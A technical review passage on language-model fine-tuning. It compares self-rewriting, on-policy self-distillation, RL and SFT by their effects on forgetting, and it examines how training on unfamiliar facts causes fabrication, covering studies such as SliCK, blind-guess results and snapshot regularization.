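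Self-rewriting brings in information from the human answer. If the model gives token v probability p_v unaided and q_v when it can see that answer, the average slope over many rewrites, at a given point in the text, is p_v − q_v. The pushes cancel where seeing the answer doesn't change the prediction, and the net push grows as the prediction changes more. For Ada Verrin's birth year, the model gives 1871 a probability of 0.01 unaided and 0.98 when it can see the human answer. The average slope is −0.97, almost as steep as the −0.99 from training on the human answer.

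The gradient doesn't show whether a surprising token carries wording or new knowledge. If the model gives both the hyphen in "cellist-composer" and the year 1871 a probability of 0.01, the loss has a slope of −0.99 with respect to each token's logit, even though the model learns punctuation from one and a fact from the other. Experiments are also needed to find out whether a large gradient will harm the model's other abilities.

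### Familiar wording

In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) asked why models often learn reasoning better from another model's answers than from human ones. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-13B-chat on up to 1,000 examples at a time from maths, coding and common-sense datasets, using either the human solutions or new ones written by GPT-4 or Claude 3.5.

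The gap was large for Mistral trained on algebra. It solved 20.6% of the algebra test after training on human solutions and 30.2% after training on GPT-4's. Its score on grade-school maths, which wasn't part of that training, fell from 41.3% to 26.4% with the human solutions but rose from 41.3% to 55.3% with GPT-4's.

The usual explanation for the advantage of training on model-written answers was that models write out more steps. Ren and colleagues proposed that the wording was also more familiar to the model being trained, which they measured by its perplexity on the answers before training. They tested the first explanation by having GPT-4 write longer answers. Mistral scored 30.2% after training on GPT-4's ordinary algebra solutions, which averaged 329 tokens. It scored 23.9% after training on detailed step-by-step solutions of 452 tokens, and 22.3% after training on human solutions that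 GPT-4 had expanded in their own style to 484 tokens. Extra detail therefore can't account for the whole advantage.

GPT-4 and Claude then paraphrased their own answers, and training on the lower-perplexity version produced the better score in all 12 comparisons, though the smallest difference was 0.1 points. Mistral scored 30.3% on algebra after training on GPT-4 answers with a perplexity of 2.1, and 23.1% after training on those with a perplexity of 4.7. However, Claude's lower-perplexity scores are identical to the scores for its direct answers, which suggests that the test compared originals with paraphrases. If paraphrasing also made the reasoning less clear, perplexity wasn't the only difference.

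Ren and colleagues also had Mistral rewrite the human solutions, using two of its own correct answers as a guide to style. On grade-school maths, Mistral scored 51.0% after training on the rewrites that passed a correctness check, compared with 43.4% after training on the human solutions. On algebra, only 24% of the rewrites passed, about 240 problems. Training on these gave 19.6%, compared with 17.4% for the human solutions to the same problems.

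Text can be familiar to a model without being on-policy, as GPT-4's answers were to Mistral, which hadn't written them. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025) later found, in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, that perplexity is also an imperfect measure of familiarity, because step-by-step or repetitive answers can have low perplexity even when the model would rarely write that way. In one test, the answers with lower perplexity (1.96 against 2.09) produced lower accuracy (59.2% against 62.7%). They instead measure the candidate text's perplexity after showing the model one of its own answers to a different question.

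### Distance from the original model

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on answers it has just written, so it's a natural place to look for the effects of on-policy text. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared RL with SFT by training dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use. Stronger models had written the SFT answers for maths and science. As accuracy on the new task rose, the RL models' scores on six unrelated benchmarks barely changed, while the SFT models' scores fell.

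Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the original model to the fine-tuned one, measured on prompts from the new task. They identified it using an image task small enough to run many times. A network had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had also learned to classify. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the parameters had moved. In the language models, it accounted for 71%.

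A made-up example shows how two equally accurate models can differ in KL divergence from the original model. Suppose that, given an image of a 4, the network assigns a probability of 0.5 to the label 4, 0.2 to 8, 0.05 each to 0 and 2, and 0.2 in total to the odd digits. The smallest change that makes it always correct is to set the odd digits' probabilities to zero and divide the others by 0.8. The divergence from the new predictions to the old ones is then −log 0.8 = 0.22. Training on data that labels every even digit as 0 also makes the network always correct, but the divergence is −log 0.05 = 3.0.

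To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to train a network on labels built from the fully accurate predictions closest to the original network's. It forgot less than the network trained with RL. So SFT doesn't have to cause severe forgetting if its targets are close enough to what the model already does.

Two differences between RL and SFT could explain RL's advantage. RL uses on-policy text, and it usually lowers the probability of wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effects of these differences on the science task by comparing four training objectives.

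| Objective | Who writes the training answers | Learns from wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The current model | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The current model | No | Low |
| SFT | Another model | No | High |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes | High |

1–0 Reinforce amounts to SFT on the current model's correct answers. It behaved like GRPO, which also trains on wrong answers. SimPO, which trains on wrong answers but not on text from the current model, behaved like SFT. The results therefore depended on whether the current model wrote the text, rather than on whether training included wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain the mechanism by which a larger divergence on one task damages performance on others.

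### Fresh text and stale text

Self-rewriting normally creates its dataset once, before training starts. SFT on a set of self-generated answers can be fixed in the same way, and Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found that such a set gives little reliable protection against losing performance on other tasks. They trained models to follow instructions, answer knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles, and measured the average drop in performance on other tasks, including maths and safety. One kind of SFT used answers from Llama-3.3-70B, and the other used correct answers that the model had written before training. The figures are percentage points lost, so a negative figure is a gain.

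| Model and training task | SFT on the 70B model's answers | SFT on its own answers | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, instructions | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, knowledge | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, arithmetic | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instructions | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, knowledge | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, arithmetic | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

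In three of the six cases, the models forgot more after training on their own answers than after training on the larger model's. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter model write 64 answers to each prompt and trained it on the one that a separate scoring model rated highest. Its average benchmark scores also fell, by 3.0 to 10.6 points depending on the language.

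This is puzzling, because keeping only a model's correct answers should give the closest fully accurate target, as in the digit example. A likely reason is that a fixed dataset contains only a few of the answers the model might have given. Chen and colleagues sampled five per prompt and discarded the wrong ones. The pushes cancel only while the text reflects the model's current predictions, so the model keeps lowering the SFT loss by shifting probability toward the texts in the dataset and away from equally good answers that aren't in it.

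Chen and colleagues found that refreshing the training text helped. At the start of each pass through the data, they had two Qwen models write new answers to instructions and knowledge questions, then trained each model on its own correct answers. These models matched or exceeded the accuracy of those trained on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. The text was only approximately on-policy because each model kept changing during a pass, so a developer may not need to generate new text at every training step, which is the compute-heavy part of RL.

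Chen and colleagues also ruled out two other explanations. RL often includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, but removing it made little difference except for Llama models on the instruction task. GRPO also compares rewards within a group of answers, but models trained with a simpler algorithm that lacks this comparison learned less and, in most cases, forgot similarly little.

Another paper found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting than *RL's Razor* did. Across its models, methods and tasks, the correlation was 0.52, and a larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting. On knowledge questions, for example, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost more ability after training on its own answers than after training on a larger model's, even though its divergence was 3.0 with its own answers and 9.2 with the larger model's. Both papers agree on the value of on-policy text, but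 KL divergence can't be the whole explanation.

### How on-policy self-distillation differs from rewriting

RL needs a way to score answers, which a human demonstration doesn't provide. On-policy self-distillation gets its training signal from the demonstration instead. In Shenfeld and colleagues' (2026) procedure, the student answers the prompt without the demonstration. It then learns to match, at each position in its answer, the probabilities of a teacher that also has the demonstration. The teacher's prompt presents the demonstration as an example and asks for a new response, but the teacher never writes one.

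After each training step, the teacher's parameters move 1% to 5% of the way towards the student's. This slow update is a compromise between freezing the teacher, which kept training stable but gave worse results, and using the current student as its own teacher, which made training unstable because small fluctuations compounded.

The method needs a teacher that can solve the task while staying close to the original model. On a tool-use dataset, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct found the right function call for 42% of requests on its own and for all of them when given the demonstration. The teacher, which is this model given the demonstration, had a KL divergence of 0.68 from the original model, compared with 1.26 for a model after ordinary SFT.

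With the teacher first in the KL divergence, as in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, the slope on each logit is p_v − q_v. Self-rewriting has the same slope when averaged over many possible rewrites, but the two methods differ in two ways. First, each rewrite contributes only one token at each position. If the teacher gives equal probability to "studied with" and "was a pupil of", a single rewrite makes one of them the target and the other counts as wrong, while the target in self-distillation gives weight to both. Second, a rewrite contains the teacher's words, while self-distillation uses the student's latest attempt, including its mistakes.

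Suppose the student writes "Ada Verrin was a Belgian composer, born in 1880". After "born in", the teacher gives 1871 a probability of 0.98, and the student gives it 0.01. The slope of −0.97 pushes the student towards the right year almost as hard as SFT would. But if the student's answer stops after "composer", the training step doesn't teach it what should follow "born in", apart from any indirect effect of making the student more likely to continue the sentence. A faithful rewrite would include the year every time.

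To test whether fresh samples mattered, Shenfeld and colleagues trained the student offline on tool use in two ways, using the same teacher. One was ordinary SFT on answers the teacher wrote, which is essentially self-rewriting. The other also used a fixed set of teacher-written answers, but trained the student to match the teacher's token probabilities. Both worked better than SFT on the demonstrations, but neither matched on-policy self-distillation, so the richer targets alone didn't account for its advantage.

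On all three skills tested, the method taught the model more and caused less forgetting than ordinary SFT. The general score, an average of six benchmarks, was 65.5 before training.

| Training task | New task, before | New task, SFT | New task, self-distillation | General score, SFT | General score, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
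| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medicine | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

Training took about four times as long as SFT because the student writes an answer at every step. The method also relies on the model being able to use a demonstration in its prompt. On science questions, it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model but seven points better with a 14-billion-parameter one.

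### Keeping the demonstration but softening the target

In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (October 2026), Zhu, An and colleagues keep the original demonstration as the training text and change only the target at each token, so they don't need to generate new text. Their method, Gold-Conditioned Distillation, also uses a teacher that is given the whole demonstration and told to repeat it. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each token of the demonstration.

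Zhu and colleagues examined token positions in a tool-use dataset where the teacher's prediction was uncertain, often because several words would fit, such as "weight" or "mass". At these positions, the original model gave the demonstration's token an average probability of 0.10, and the teacher gave it 0.55. The average slope at the start of training is therefore −0.90 under SFT and −0.45 under their method.

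SFT raised the token's probability to 0.94. Gold-Conditioned Distillation raised it to 0.86, above the teacher's initial 0.55, because the teacher gradually follows the student. The original model's five most likely tokens held 88% of the probability at these positions before training, 5% after SFT and 10% after Gold-Conditioned Distillation, so the softer target preserved only a small part of their original probability.

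Forgetting fell by a correspondingly small amount. After training on tool use, four models kept 0.04 to 0.8 points more of their general score than with SFT, but they scored 1 to 8 points higher on the new task. On-policy self-distillation preserved the general score better than either method in three of the four models.

### When little changes because little is learned

A low rate of forgetting is only impressive if the model also learned a lot, since a model that learns nothing will forget nothing. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the simpler RL algorithm left Llama-3.1-8B's other abilities intact but improved arithmetic by only 7.5 points, compared with 25.5 for SFT. GRPO improved arithmetic by 60.4 points, also without forgetting, so a model doesn't always have to learn less to avoid forgetting.

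On-policy self-distillation passes the same test for skills. Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) also checked whether it merely made the model more consistent at what it could already do. If so, its advantage should disappear when each model gets many attempts at a problem, but it remained at 128 attempts. They also trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, which reasons at length before answering, on medical answers without such reasoning. SFT shortened its responses by 29% and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation shortened them by 9% and raised its accuracy to 43.7%.

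The evidence on new facts conflicts. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its training data ended. The model could answer none of them before this training. It answered 80% correctly after SFT and 89% after self-distillation. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 80% and 98%.

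Zhu and colleagues found the opposite with news from September 2025 and January 2026. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Model | Before | SFT | On-policy self-distillation | Gold-Conditioned Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1.5 | 36.8 | 10.3 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 1.0 | 35.5 | 7.8 | 38.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.3 | 48.3 | 5.8 | 45.8 |

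Zhu and colleagues blame the student's early answers, which are mostly wrong when it knows nothing about the subject and give the teacher little useful material. Differences in set-up probably contributed too. In the disaster test, the teacher saw both the source article and the answer. Accuracy fell to 75% with only the article, and lower still with only the answer. Zhu and colleagues' method relies on the answer. They also used the same learning rate for every method, while Shenfeld and colleagues tuned each one separately. The shared rate may have put self-distillation at a disadvantage. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, self-distillation lowered Llama's tool-use score from 52.6% to 35.1%, a sign that training went wrong, rather than that the model changed too little.

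Neither paper tested self-rewriting on new facts. A faithful rewrite contains every fact in the demonstration, so self-rewriting shouldn't depend on the student generating text about the subject first, and it would probably teach the facts about as well as SFT does.

Learning the news also lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of popular falsehoods. Models trained with SFT or Gold-Conditioned Distillation lost 14 to 22 points on it, compared with at most 4 on MMLU. The softer target barely reduced the drop. After on-policy self-distillation, TruthfulQA results ranged from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 0.5, but those models had learned few of the new facts, so the result doesn't show whether the method can teach facts without lowering TruthfulQA scores.

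## How training on unfamiliar facts leads to fabrication

A faithful paraphrase keeps every fact in the human answer that the model doesn't know, so training on it pushes the model to state those facts almost as strongly as training on the original would. The facts are true, so it isn't obvious why learning them should make a model say false things about other subjects. Researchers have proposed two mechanisms. The model may learn a habit of answering without knowing, or the new facts may damage old ones that it stores in a similar way.

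### The behaviour-cloning argument

In a 2023 talk summarised by the AI news site The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that even correct demonstrations can teach a model to make things up. In his picture, a pretrained model contains something like a graph of facts, and fine-tuning teaches it a function that reads from the graph to produce an answer. If a demonstration gives "Sci-Fi" as the genre of *Star Wars*, a model that already has this fact learns to answer from the graph. Another demonstration might give *Solo* as the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If that fact isn't in the graph, the model learns to answer without a fact to read. Schulman calls training on demonstrations behaviour cloning, since the model learns to copy the behaviour they show.

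The people who write demonstrations can't avoid this by being careful, because they don't know which facts the model has learned. Schulman expected the same problem when a larger model writes the answers. A small model trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to attempt questions that only ChatGPT could answer correctly, and would hallucinate more often.

Goldberg (2023) gives a more detailed version of the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. It applies only to questions that the model must answer from memory, not to creative writing or to tasks like summarising a supplied text. According to Goldberg, when a demonstration contains a fact the model lacks, the model may memorise that one question and answer, which does no harm but teaches it little. Or it may generalise, as fine-tuning is meant to make it do, and learn to invent answers.

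Goldberg concluded that developers have to use RL for such questions. An invented answer is usually wrong, so it gets a low score, and the model learns to rely on what it knows or to abstain. Demonstrations of "I don't know" don't solve the problem by themselves, because their writer would need to know which questions the model can't answer. A model that copies another model's refusals may decline questions it could have answered.

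Goldberg says the argument "provably holds", but the post contains no proof, and whether a model memorises or generalises has to be tested by experiment. One commenter objected that fine-tuning usually updates the whole network, so it could add the missing fact, as pretraining does. Another cited OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, in which the model trained only on demonstrations hallucinated less than the models also trained with RL from human feedback. A third commenter replied that this was true only of the largest model. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) still describes RL's effect on hallucination as debated.

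### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

Testing the argument requires a way to find out which facts a model lacks. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) developed one called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). They applied it to PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had not yet been fine-tuned, using short questions generated from the Wikidata database.

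For each question, they wrote ten prompts, each beginning with four other randomly chosen questions and their answers. From each prompt they took one greedy answer, made by choosing the most probable token at every step, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. This gave 170 answers per question, which they sorted as follows.

| Category | Correct greedy answers | Correct sampled answers | Share of questions |
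|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All | Any number | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some | Any number | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None | At least one | 17% |
| Unknown | None | None | 36% |

The capital of Toledo District, in Belize, was classed as MaybeKnown because some of the model's greedy answers gave the correct town, Punta Gorda, and others gave Belmopan, the national capital.

The categories are estimates. Gekhman and colleagues marked an answer correct only if it exactly matched the expected one, and when they checked 100 answers marked wrong, ten differed from the expected answer only in wording or level of detail. But the Unknown label was mostly accurate, since the models still got at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right after fine-tuning on other questions.

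### Slow learning, then more errors

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of 6,142 questions in which the share of Unknown facts ranged from 0% to 100%. They trained a copy of the model on each set for 50 epochs (passes through the data) and tested each copy on questions about other subjects.

The models learned Unknown facts much more slowly than Known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after five to ten epochs, when a model had learned most of the Known examples and few of the Unknown ones. At that point, deleting the Unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference. By the end of training, each model had memorised its whole training set, and the Unknown examples had clearly lowered test accuracy. The largest drop was 14 points.

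A simple equation fitted the results from all the training sets and epochs well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (Known examples learned / N) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned / N)

N is the size of the training set, and accuracy is a percentage. If half the examples are Unknown, learning them all should lower accuracy by 0.5 × 8.3, or about 4.2 points. Accuracy with that mixture did fall by 4.2 points, from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% at the end of training.

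The errors included many facts the model had previously recalled reliably. A model trained only on Unknown facts answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly at its best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 epochs. Gekhman and colleagues count these failures as hallucinations but acknowledge that their method can't show whether the model has lost a fact or still stores it but fails to produce it.

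Training only on the most familiar facts gave a peak accuracy of 40.5%, compared with 43.6% for training on MaybeKnown facts, which the model knew imperfectly. Training on MaybeKnown facts made the model better at recalling other facts of this kind.

Two further experiments seemed to support Schulman's account. In one, Gekhman and colleagues tested the models on seven kinds of question that were absent from training. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are might affect answers about who founded a company. Accuracy again fell as the models learned more Unknown facts, though by at most 6 points. The researchers took this as evidence that the models had learned a general habit of giving ungrounded answers.

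In the other experiment, they replaced the answers to Unknown training questions with "I don't know". When trained on the half-Unknown set and stopped at the best point, the model attempted 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Of all the test questions, it got 36% right and 22% wrong, and declined 41%. With the original answers, it got 43% right and 57% wrong. Relabelling therefore removed more than half the errors but lowered the share of correct answers by about seven percentage points. Further training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model attempted. The experiment doesn't show which mechanism was at work, because "I don't know" removes both the demonstration of guessing and the new fact.

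### How models answer what they never knew

Gekhman and colleagues measured damage to existing knowledge. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at questions that the model couldn't answer in the first place. They suggest that fine-tuning teaches a model to make a well-informed "blind guess" on such questions. Even if a model can't connect an unfamiliar question to its answer, it can lower its loss by learning what kinds of answer tend to follow unfamiliar questions. The best guess of this kind is the single distribution P that minimises the total loss over the unfamiliar training examples:

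P_unf = argmin over P of Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the training answer to unfamiliar question i, and L is the loss. For SFT, P_unf is the frequency of each answer among the unfamiliar examples. Suppose half the unfamiliar multiple-choice questions have the answer B and half have C. A model that gives each of the four options a probability of 0.25 has an average loss of log 4 = 1.39. Giving B and C 0.5 each halves the loss to log 2 = 0.69, even though the model has learned none of the facts.

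Kang and colleagues set up this situation by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one training set, all four answer letters were equally common. In another, the answers to the unfamiliar questions were always B or C. The two resulting models both favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on the even mix moved towards equal probabilities for all four letters, while the other moved towards an even split between B and C.

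A similar pattern appeared with TriviaQA, a set of short-answer trivia questions. A model trained on the true answers gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A second model, trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, increasingly gave that response instead. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned to questions at random, and how often it abstained didn't depend on whether it knew the answer.

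So demonstrations can teach a model to abstain at the right times, as long as the developer first tests what the model knows. RL isn't strictly necessary for this, contrary to Goldberg's claim. It isn't sufficient either, because the result depends on the reward for abstaining. Kang and colleagues also trained models with RL on multiple-choice questions, with a reward of 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. A random guess among four options averages 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75. On unfamiliar questions, models learned to guess when abstaining earned −3 and to abstain when it earned 0.

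Forgetting can't explain these results, because the models didn't know the answers before training. The results show that training examples determine what a model does when it lacks an answer, but they don't show that fine-tuning creates the tendency to guess, because the pretrained model was already guessing. Kang and colleagues judged a TriviaQA question unfamiliar by counting the wrong answers that the pretrained model gave when prompted with a few examples.

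### Fabrication without fine-tuning

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found in *How do language models learn facts?* that this kind of guessing can begin during pretraining. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. They then measured the models' predictions about people who weren't in the training data.

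When a model has no information about a person, its best prediction gives each attribute a probability equal to its general frequency. With 200 equally common birthplaces, for instance, each should get a probability of 1/200, for a loss of log 200 ≈ 5.3. A model that instead gives one city a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly over the others has an average loss of about 7.6. This is worse than the uniform prediction because the model gives a high probability to a city that is nearly always wrong.

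At first, the models in the experiment learned only general frequencies. As they began to learn facts about particular people, they also became overconfident about people they had not seen, though less confident than about those they had. Fine-tuning on unknown facts may strengthen this overconfidence, but it can't be the only cause.

Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on biographies of new people. Performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse, and mixing in the old biographies only partly prevented it. Fine-tuning on biographies of some of the original people did not cause this collapse.

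The models' attention patterns, which govern how information moves between tokens, stayed almost the same, and a tiny network with no attention layers also reproduced the main results. Zucchet and colleagues therefore trace the loss to the feed-forward layers, which work somewhat like a lookup table from names to facts. They argue that adding new entries corrupts existing ones.

The timing differs in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, where accuracy fell as the model learned the new facts rather than before. This may be partly because Zucchet and colleagues plotted loss, which can rise sharply while the correct answer is still the most probable one.

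### Overwriting and how to prevent it

Kaplan and colleagues, including the SliCK paper's lead author, attributed the fabrication mainly to corruption of stored facts. They repeated the earlier experiment with 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions, mostly using Qwen2.5-1.5B. Accuracy on other HighlyKnown questions peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts. It didn't fall when they left the Unknown facts out of training.

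They then tried snapshot regularization. They trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and froze a copy of it. They then continued training the model on the full mixture, penalizing predictions that drifted from the copy's. A copy frozen before the model had learned the format worked less well.

The table compares this method with several that act on the parameters instead. Weight decay shrinks parameters towards zero, and elastic weight consolidation limits changes to those that seem most important for a sample of known facts. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly after training.

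| Training method | Unknown facts in the training set | Known facts outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Weight decay | 90.9 | 80.4 |
| Penalty on distance from the frozen copy's parameters | 94.9 | 80.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94.8 | 82.6 |
| LoRA | 94.8 | 83.4 |
| Snapshot regularization | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Training only the attention layers | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| SFT on known facts only | – | 95.8 |

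Snapshot regularization reduced the drop from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Training only the attention layers also protected old facts, but did so by preventing the model from learning new ones. For two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, accuracy on known facts was 85% to 86% after ordinary SFT and about 95% with snapshot regularization.

It may seem odd that a model can learn thousands of new answers while staying close to a copy that doesn't know them. The gradient helps explain it. Let p be the model's probability for a token and f the frozen copy's, and let y be 1 for the token in the training text and 0 for the others. Leaving aside a temperature setting in the penalty, the slope of the combined loss for that token's logit is

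(p − y) + λ(p − f)

With λ = 1, as in these experiments, the slope is zero when p = (y + f) / 2. If the frozen copy gave the new answer a probability of 0.01, training should stop raising that probability at about 0.5. The new answer is then the most probable one, which is all the accuracy test requires. The remaining probability stays distributed much as it was in the frozen copy. The model can therefore be highly accurate on the new facts while being much less confident in them than it would be after ordinary SFT.

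Accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less securely. For MaybeKnown facts outside the training set, it fell from about 64% to 43% with ordinary SFT and to 58% with the snapshot penalty. Accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts also fell when Kaplan and colleagues left out all unknown facts and trained the model on HighlyKnown facts alone. It dropped from about 16% to between 4% and 5%, compared with about 14% after training on the full mixture.

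They also tested the methods on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, where facts are scattered through ordinary instructions and answers. The factual test had 229 questions that the original model could answer reliably, as judged by the SliCK procedure. In this test's format, the model scored about 82% before fine-tuning.

| Training method | Best factual accuracy | Final factual accuracy | Preferred answers (AlpacaEval) |
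|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 86.9 | 79.5 | 50.5 |
| Snapshot regularization | 85.2 | 85.2 | 52.3 |
| Attention layers only | 86.0 | 86.0 | 47.2 |

The benefit carried over, but the differences are small. Ordinary SFT ended about six questions below where it started and 17 below its peak, which it reached after three of the five epochs. The test also didn't include a version of Alpaca without the unknown facts, so it can't show that they caused the decline. The next section covers an experiment that varied the share of known claims in instruction data.

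### Why similar names matter

To find out how the new facts cause damage, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena). Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question, range of answers and training procedure were the same for both groups.

The model learned all one million new facts with both kinds of label, but its accuracy on known places fell by 39 points with name-like labels and by no more than 4 with identifiers. The drops should have been similar if the model were learning a habit of answering without knowing, or if it were running out of room to store facts.

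Kaplan and colleagues found the same trend in intermediate cases, which they made by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of identifiers. They measured how similar the model's internal representation of each kind of label was to its representations of real cities, then trained the model on 10,000 facts for each kind.

| Label | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy on known places |
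|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The choice of answer made little difference. With a million facts, places whose names resembled real ones caused drops of 38 to 41 points, whether the "countries" given as answers were real, invented or random identifiers.

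Kaplan and colleagues tested whether snapshot regularization works simply by making the model change less. In the 10,000-fact setting with name-like labels, they replaced it with a penalty on the squared distance between the current parameters and the snapshot's, with a gradient of matching size. The drop stayed near 10 points. A stronger penalty reduced the drop only by preventing the model from learning the new facts. Applying the snapshot penalty to just the frozen copy's 76 most likely tokens, however, cut the drop to about 3 points, while applying it to 76 random tokens did not help. The benefit therefore seems to come from preserving the relative probabilities the model assigns to plausible answers.

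### The associative-memory formula

Kaplan and colleagues explain these results by treating a model's factual knowledge as an associative memory. Each subject x has a key, kₓ, which is a list of numbers representing it inside the model. Each possible answer y has its own list, u_y. The memory W stores a fact by linking its subject's key to its answer:

W = Σₓ u_answer(x) kₓᵀ

To retrieve a fact, the model computes a score for each possible answer, u_yᵀ W kₓ, and gives the answer with the highest score. Now suppose that training adds a new subject j with answer a. To a first approximation, one step changes the score of answer y for an old subject h by

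change = η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. The angle brackets are dot products, which measure how far two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The first bracket shows how strongly the new fact favours answer y, and the second how much of that push reaches the old subject. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan, because Milan has a similar key. An identifier with a very different key would barely affect Milan.

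Over many new facts, these small disturbances add up. The formula for the chance that the model forgets fact h is

P(forget h) ≈ g( m_h / (η √(S_h / d)) )

Here m_h is the margin, or the correct answer's lead over the next-best answer before training. S_h is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old subject's key and all the new ones, d is the number of dimensions in a key, and g is a decreasing function. Forgetting is therefore more likely when there are more new facts, when their subjects are more similar to the old one, and when the old fact's margin was smaller to begin with. The last point fits the finding that MaybeKnown facts are more easily forgotten.

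The formula also suggests why penalizing changes in the parameters doesn't help much. The penalty is the same for two equally large changes, even if one disturbs many stored facts and the other disturbs none. The snapshot penalty instead applies to the answer scores, where the disturbance appears.

However, the published similarities don't fit the formula across both experiments. Using them as the overlaps gives an S_h of about 200,000 for a million identifiers at 0.45 and about 5,000 for 10,000 name-like labels at 0.71. The identifiers should then have caused the larger drop, but they caused a drop of 4 points and the name-like labels caused a drop of 10. Kaplan and colleagues describe the theory as qualitative, and the similarities may include features common to all text that don't affect fact retrieval. For the theory to hold, the overlaps relevant to retrieval must differ much more between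 names and identifiers than these similarities do.

### Whether one account rules out the other

The identifier experiment is strong evidence against one version of the behaviour-cloning argument, in which a habit of guessing spreads to questions the model can answer. Training with identifiers gave the model as much practice at answering unknown questions as training with names did, yet the model kept nearly all its old knowledge.

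Gekhman and colleagues had inferred such a spread from the errors on new kinds of question, but overwriting could also explain those errors. One kind of training question asked where an organisation was founded, and one new kind asked who founded an organisation. The organisations were different, but their names may well have had similar keys.

Schulman and Goldberg were mainly concerned with what a model does when it has no answer. But Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts that the model had known, because they define hallucination as losing such a fact. Their set-up also couldn't have detected a new habit of guessing. A model that always gives an answer will be wrong on almost every question whose answer it never knew, both before and after training, so its rate of fabrication has no room to rise. A suitable test would start with a model that sometimes declines to answer and count how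 often it stops declining after it learns new facts.

Random identifiers would be a poor choice for that test because they look nothing like real names. A model could learn to guess whenever it sees one and still decline questions about an obscure village. Kang and colleagues' models learned to abstain specifically on unfamiliar questions when their training answers did so, so a model could plausibly learn a habit this narrow.

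Their results don't rule out overwriting either, since they didn't track what happened to known facts as the models learned new ones. Guessing and overwriting could come from the same process. In the associative-memory formula, a fact the model never knew has a margin close to zero, so a small influence from similar training examples could decide the answer. The model will tend to give whatever answers are most common in those examples, whether they are B and C or "I don't know". Kaplan and colleagues don't make this connection, and it would require unfamiliar questions to have something in common in the model's internal representations.

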